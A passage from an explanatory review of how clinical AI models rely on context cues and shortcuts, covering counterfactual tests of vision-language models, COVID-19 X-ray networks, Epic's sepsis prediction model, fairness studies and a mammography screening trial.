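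No real record would contain these trap sentences. Old reports about other parts of the body are more realistic. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) added up to five invented earlier reports, such as those for a brain scan and a knee X-ray, to a chest X-ray and its text. The accuracy of LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, fell from 0.79 to 0.66, while GPT-5 fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.86 to 0.85. One of the five was an earlier chest X-ray report that contradicted the current finding, so it was relevant to the case, unlike the knee report. On this evidence, the added reports have little effect on the strongest models.

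Whether an answer should stay the same when a case is altered is sometimes a matter of judgment. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) deals with this by giving its altered cases to clinicians as well as models. The alterations change the patient's gender, the style of the language or the format of the case, and both groups answer the same three questions about managing the patient. If the clinicians' decisions also shift with the style, it is harder to call a shift in the model's decision an error.

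These tests also need to measure how often a model's answer changes when the question stays the same. *Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) put a sentence stating the patient's race and sex in front of 150 exam questions and compared the answers with those to the original questions. The answer changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons across six models. But the models ran with a setting that makes their answers partly random, and the paper doesn't report how often answers changed on repeated runs of the same question. The added sentence also gave the patient's age as 45 by default, so one case began "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman". A model may answer that case differently because the wording is confusing rather than because of bias.

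### Counterfactuals written by the model

The same study also reversed the disease-changed test by having the models write the edit. Each model answered a question, received another answer option as a target, and had to make the smallest realistic change to the question that would make the target correct. It then answered its revised question. The edit counted as valid if the model now chose the target and the change was small and plausible.

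In one successful edit, the original patient weighed 50 kg and needed a first dose of 60 mL/kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units/mL = 1,500 units of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. The target answer was 3,000 units, and MedGemma 27B reached it by changing the patient's weight to 100 kg. In one failed edit, GPT-4o-mini changed the sex of a patient with an inflamed bowel from male to female, which did not change the answer.

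Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid, and MedGemma 27B produced 95 of them. It answered 87% of the original questions correctly and succeeded in 63% of its attempts. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 82% correctly but succeeded in only 10% of its attempts. In 57% of the failures, the change was too weak to alter the answer, and in another 26% the model changed the case too much.

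The target was the first option that differed from the model's answer, and some options cannot be made correct by a small change. In the heparin question, one option was that the dose could not be calculated. Low scores may therefore not show that most of these models answer correctly without using the facts that the answers depend on. But all six models were given the same 150 questions, so impossible targets may explain a low average better than they explain the gap between MedGemma and DeepSeek.

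The scoring can also be too lenient. The model that wrote the revised question also answered it, and no clinician checked whether the edit had made the target answer correct. A model that is wrong about a disease could write an edit based on that error, answer accordingly and pass. The score therefore measures whether a model's edits change its own answers as intended.

Edits that a model writes itself may be more useful for checking a diagnosis than for testing the model. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) has a model list the groups of findings that support its diagnosis, then remove, weaken or reverse one group while copying the rest of the case word for word. The model then evaluates the edited case. If it makes the same diagnosis without the evidence it had cited, a doctor has reason to ask what the diagnosis was based on.

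### When the text contradicts the image

Pairing one patient's text with another patient's image can give a vision-language model a disease-changed test and an appearance-changed test at once. Restrepo and colleagues took 1,000 chest X-rays, half normal and half with one of five abnormalities, and asked eight models whether each was abnormal. With matching text and image, accuracy was between 0.66 and 0.83. When the researchers swapped in the text of a patient with the opposite label, accuracy fell to between 0.17 and 0.34. When they swapped the image instead, it barely changed for most models. GPT-5 scored 0.83 with matching inputs, 0.18 with the wrong text and 0.82 with the wrong image.

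These two findings are largely the same, because both swaps produce an image and a text that disagree. The researchers counted the image's label as correct after a text swap and the text's label as correct after an image swap. A model that always follows the text will therefore fail after a text swap and pass after an image swap. GPT-5's two scores add up to exactly 1, as they should if it treated both kinds of conflict alike.

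Following the text is less foolish than it sounds. Given only the text, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time, and given only the image, 67%. Suppose that normal and abnormal X-rays are equally common and that the two sources make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the probability that the text is right is

(0.83 × 0.33) / (0.83 × 0.33 + 0.17 × 0.67) = 0.71.

A model that reads X-rays this poorly should therefore rely on the text, as long as the text usually belongs to the patient. The image would become more reliable than the text only if more than about 24% of records contained text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. In the experiment, all of them did, and nobody told the models. A radiologist who reads the image correctly 95% of the time should trust the image instead.

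The text may also have had an unfair advantage. Restrepo and colleagues describe it in some places as the radiologist's report and in others as the patient's history and the reason for the X-ray. If it was the report, it came from the same source as the labels.

Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, added reliable text for the same image, a control that such a test needs. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to choose among 12 findings on 240 chest X-rays, and looked only at the cases each model had got right from the image alone. A misleading preliminary note changed 78% of those answers on average, and 85% of the changed answers matched the finding in the note. A reliable note changed only 13%. An earlier X-ray from the wrong patient changed 36%, but one from the right patient changed 29%, so most of that effect came from adding a second image at all.

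The models again performed poorly from the image alone, choosing the correct finding in 8% to 36% of cases, where guessing would give 8%. Some of the correct answers that the notes overturned were therefore probably lucky guesses. For GPT-5.5, a reliable note raised accuracy from 30% to 71%. A model that ignored notes would avoid errors from misleading ones but lose that gain.

Instructions can make a model less likely to be misled by a note. In a small trial with GPT-5.5, Lee and colleagues told the model to prefer the image whenever the image and the note disagreed, and the share of correct answers overturned by a misleading note fell from 77% to 41%. Telling the model only that the image was the main evidence had no clear effect, and Restrepo and colleagues had no success with a similar instruction. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the test with reliable notes, so the instruction that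 helped may also have made the model disregard useful information.

When the text and image conflict, a better response would be to report the mismatch, since the note may belong to another patient. Neither study allowed that response. *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025) did test for it. Claude 3.5 detected 35% of mismatches, and the other models detected 15% or fewer. All of those models are now several generations old.

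Whether deference to the text is acceptable also depends on who wrote it and who will read the answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested AI on 61 cases with no clinician input, with an expert's input and with deliberately misleading input, and the title gives the result. A model that adopts an expert's correct view will be right more often. But if the doctor who wrote the note treats the model's answer as a second opinion on the X-ray, they are counting the same evidence twice, as with the hip fracture network.

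## Evidence from hospitals and screening trials

Counterfactual tests deliberately use cases that are rare in a clinic, so a model could fail them and still serve most patients well. The fullest evidence so far on whether the same failures appear in ordinary care comes from a sepsis alert that hundreds of US hospitals installed. Researchers had already seen the problem when they moved X-ray neural networks from one hospital to another.

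### Networks at a new hospital

A network that relies on one hospital's markers or scanners should become less accurate at another hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. Performance varied between hospitals. Later researchers cite the study as evidence that networks can detect pneumonia from differences in the text printed on X-rays.

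DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, ran a similar check on COVID-19 networks. Following the design of several published models, they combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 from journal figures and websites with 112,120 X-rays without it from an NIH collection. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore separated the diagnoses perfectly. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did much worse on the combined dataset, even though the Spanish X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from the same region.

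Even a model that tracks disease can show a drop like this if the disease is harder to see in the new images. Journals tend to print clear examples, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labeled positive may have had nothing visible on their X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, and simpler networks did no better.

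They also ran a small counterfactual test by swapping the left-right markers between one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the disease-free image and fell about 280-fold for the other. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a larger effect on the disease-free image, and none did on the other. The test used only one pair of images, but the result fits the drop at new hospitals. RadEdit's edited images later exposed the same weakness in a network trained on two separate collections.

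The two kinds of evidence can disagree. A good result at a second hospital doesn't rule out a shortcut, because some shortcuts work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray view in images from outside hospitals as well. If hospitals everywhere use one view more often for very sick patients, a network that relies on the view will score well everywhere.

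Better data collection can remove some cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that were each built to detect one specific difference between images with and without COVID-19. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals.

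### A sepsis alert and the doctors' suspicion

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model to predict sepsis. Every 20 minutes, the model adds up weighted facts from a patient's record to produce a score from 0 to 100. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 triggered an alert.

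One of the model's inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the order is a context cue, much like a chest drain. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how well the model worked without such cues in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen) before the patient met the formal criteria.

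The researchers took the model's highest score for each stay and varied how late in the stay a score could count:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Until discharge** | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| **Until the patient met the sepsis criteria** | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| **Until clinicians first acted** | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

This model would have seemed good if evaluated over the whole stay, but it did no better than chance before clinicians acted, when a warning would be most useful. Excluding scores after the first blood culture order lowered the AUC most, to 0.53, compared with 0.61 when scores were counted until the first fluids.

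An earlier cut-off hides more than the cue, as does a black box over the lungs. When clinicians first acted, the typical record of a patient with sepsis contained 22 orders, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, personal details and past visits, with no information about orders. With the earlier cut-off, its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. The difference of 0.06 is a better estimate than the full 0.15 of how much Epic's model depended on the doctors' suspicion, although the two models also differ in other ways.

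The scoring method may explain part of the remaining drop. Patients without sepsis typically stayed 86 hours, long enough for 258 predictions, while patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after 5 hours, or 15 predictions. If each prediction were an independent random number, the highest of 258 would exceed the highest of 15 about 95% of the time. Real scores change slowly, so the effect would be much smaller, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers counted scores until discharge for patients without sepsis. Still, the effect could explain why the AUC was slightly below 0.5. It would have lowered the comparison model's AUC in a similar way, which is another reason to trust the difference between the models more than the 0.47.

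Doctors' actions can predict much about what happens to patients. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on administrative data from 42.9 million hospital admissions, without vital signs or test results. From patients' personal details, the information available at admission and the first day's charges, the models predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, a long stay with 0.82 and readmission within 30 days with 0.71. These scores were close to published results for models that used full medical records. As with networks trained on covered images, the results show that a model could use doctors' actions as a cue, but not that a particular model relies on them.

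Epic replied that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients, according to Becker's article *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. The model could help patients even if Kamran and colleagues are right, because an alert might speed up treatment for a patient whom one doctor already suspects of having sepsis.

### The second version

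Epic released a new version in 2022, which each hospital system can train on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. They tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems and repeated the check against clinicians' first orders:

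| Health system | AUC before the sepsis criteria | AUC before clinicians acted |
|---|---|---|
| **University of Michigan** | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| **Oregon Health & Science University** | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| **Emory** | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| **MetroHealth** | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The drop is now only 0.01 to 0.03. The new version also did better than the original at every site. On the same patients, the original had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 before the sepsis criteria were met. This is good evidence that the new version depends much less on orders that clinicians have already placed.

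The high AUCs need more caution because these patients include people who went home after an emergency visit. A model can easily give someone with a sprained ankle a lower score than someone with sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version silently at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, so no alert could influence care. Of 198,494 visits, 68% were emergency visits without admission. The overall AUC was 0.89, but it was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom doctors have a harder choice to make.

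Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's test, counting only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotics. The AUC did not change under the definition of sepsis they had used to train the model. That result was almost guaranteed, because that definition dates the start of sepsis from a culture or antibiotics. The AUC fell slightly under another definition, which dates sepsis from abnormal vital signs and failing organs.

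In the lactate test, by contrast, the AUC under the training definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when scores were counted only until the first lactate order. This drop is hard to reconcile with the statement in the paper's discussion that performance did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. But it may not mean that the model relied on lactate orders, because another measure, which tends to rise when more of the patients have sepsis, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The restriction may therefore have left a sicker group of patients, among whom sepsis is harder to pick out.

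The labels are also a problem, because Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everyone missed therefore counts as healthy. A model that predicts whom doctors will treat would score well on these labels, even when it makes the prediction hours before treatment. Doctors also saw the alerts during the study, and an alert could lead a doctor to order the culture needed for the patient to count as having sepsis. A large effect of this kind is unlikely, because the share of patients with sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched versions.

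A warning that comes before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis may also be too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read case histories based on eight real patients with sepsis. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patients met the criteria. Dutta and colleagues found that, at a balanced cut-off, warnings typically came only 3.4 hours before, though they studied different patients.

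### When a context cue is good evidence

One objection to all these tests is that they treat reliance on a context cue as a fault, although doctors use context constantly. Breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with light skin, so a model that ignores sex or skin tone discards information. In the invented set of 1,000 X-rays, a visible drain raises the probability of a pneumothorax from 10% to 89%. If using the drain makes a model more accurate, patients may be better off with it than with a model that ignores the drain and makes more mistakes. Over-adjustment in matched comparisons raises a similar problem.

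There is some evidence that patients benefit. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after an alert based on Epic's model was introduced. But the study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alert made staff notice and record more of the mild cases, the death rate would have fallen even if no life had been saved. Kamran and colleagues cite another study, in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

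Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) accept much of the objection in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They treat a network's use of age as a shortcut only if it makes the network less fair without considerably improving its performance. They consider a network fair if its sensitivity and false alarm rate do not change with the patient's age.

To test for this, they added a second output, which estimates the patient's age, to a network that detects fluid around the lung. They then trained 125 versions, training some to retain more information about age and others to retain less. If the versions that retain more are also less fair, the use of age is probably causing the unfairness.

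In the original data, patients with fluid were on average 3 years older than the others, and the correlation between age information and unfairness was weak (0.22, where 1 is perfect). The researchers then removed patients to widen the age gap to 11 years, and the correlation rose to 0.67. When they instead removed patients to match the ages, they found no significant correlation. The wider gap also raised the AUC slightly, from 0.88 to 0.90, because age then helped predict the label. A developer who looked only at the AUC would therefore have preferred the data that produced the least fair networks.

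The amount of age information in a network was, by itself, a poor predictor of how much its error rate changed with age. Among networks that could estimate age about equally well, error rates changed by about 2% per decade of age in those trained on matched ages and by 47% in those trained with the wider age gap.

A model for skin conditions often missed acne in older people, and the patients with acne were almost 19 years younger than the others. But the correlation between age information and unfairness was only 0.18 and not statistically significant, and Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was not the main cause. They may be right, but 0.18 is close to the 0.22 they treated as evidence of a shortcut for fluid, so the two results hardly justify opposite conclusions.

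### When the cue stops working

The main reply to the objection is that a cue's value depends on local practice, which can change while the disease stays the same. Suppose the hospital with the 1,000 invented X-rays opens a heart surgery unit, and 200 more of the disease-free patients have a drain. Of the 290 X-rays with a drain, 80 show a pneumothorax, or 28%. The drain detector still gives all 290 a score of 0.89. A pneumothorax looks the same as before, so a model that detects the air would not need retraining.

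A cue can also fail while practice stays the same, if the model's users care most about cases where the disease appears without the cue. The drain detector misses every untreated pneumothorax, and Epic's first model didn't help before doctors had acted. Brown and colleagues similarly argue that a model relying on personal characteristics will tend to miss breast cancer in men and melanoma in people with dark skin.

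*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models work better at other hospitals once developers remove their reliance on patients' age, sex or race. The study used 3,456 networks trained on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. In ordinary networks, the share of missed disease differed by up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Training methods that removed demographic information closed much of the gap between groups with little or no loss in AUC.

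On X-rays from other collections, the networks largely kept their order when ranked by AUC, but often not when ranked by fairness. The researchers examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a personal characteristic. In five, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly associated with greater fairness elsewhere. A network trained at Stanford wrongly cleared men and women at almost the same rate there, but on the Boston X-rays that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

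Removing information about personal characteristics still helped on average. The networks that contained the least of it had smaller gaps in new collections than those chosen for having the smallest gaps in the original data. So a small gap at one hospital may not carry over to others, and knowing what information a network contains can help predict how it will behave elsewhere. For some diagnoses, however, the fairer networks' probabilities matched actual frequencies less evenly across groups. Yang and colleagues also accept that where a characteristic causes disease, developers should match the model's reliance on it to its true effect instead of removing that reliance.

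The problem persists in larger models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) describes a chest X-ray model that missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients. The gaps between groups were larger for the model than for the radiologists it was compared with.

### What a randomised trial settles

Accuracy and fairness are only indirect evidence about whether patients benefit. A randomised trial gives more direct evidence because it compares what happens to people under two ways of working. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or by radiologists with AI support. Screening detected 80.5% of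 cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and the AI group did not have more false alarms.

Random assignment should have balanced the two groups on age, breast density, type of machine and all other factors, including unrecorded cues. The matched comparisons in earlier sections could not do this. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the AI-supported procedure detected a larger share of cancers, whatever features the model used.

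The remaining cancers appeared between screenings. The AI group had 12% fewer of these, but the difference was not statistically significant. For every 100 cancers in the usual group, screening detected 74 and 26 appeared later. If the groups were the same size, these figures imply that the AI group would have had about 95 detected at screening and about 23 that appeared later. That is 21 more cancers found at screening, but only 3 fewer between screenings. Many of the other 18 might have been found at a later screening. Some might never have caused harm, which was Adamson and Welch's concern.

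The trial does not show how the model recognised the extra cancers. The model may have detected faint tumours that radiologists overlook, or it may have drawn attention to women at higher risk for other reasons, whose images the radiologists then examined more closely. A model that responded to every star-shaped density, including harmless scars, could also have helped if radiologists dismissed the scars. The trial compared two procedures that both included radiologists' judgment. Its results don't establish whether a hospital with different machines or less experienced readers would get the same benefit.

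The features a model relies on matter more when fewer people check its results. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, Yao and Chae (2026) discuss a study of 30,724 examinations from Norway's screening programme, in which a commercial model had an AUC of 0.93. The Norwegian researchers propose that radiologists read only the scans with a high AI score. On past scans, this would have cut the radiologists' reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. If the model gave a cancer a low score because a familiar cue was absent, no radiologist would read the scan. Researchers could check for this failure before the system is used in screening by running a disease-changed test with tumours that lack the usual cues.

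### What regulators require

Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test clinical AI models on data from outside hospitals, and relied on the developer's assessment. They argue that regulators should consider monitoring models in use, including whether differences between patient groups grow. DeGrave writes in his dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), that even the developers of approved systems often cannot tell how those systems reach their answers.

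Requiring a test at a second hospital would catch a model that relies on the first hospital's markers. A model that relies on the X-ray view or on doctors' orders could still pass, because those cues accompany disease at most hospitals. To detect this reliance, a regulator would also need results on cases where only the cue or only the disease is present, or, for a model like Epic's, on data from before anyone suspected the disease.
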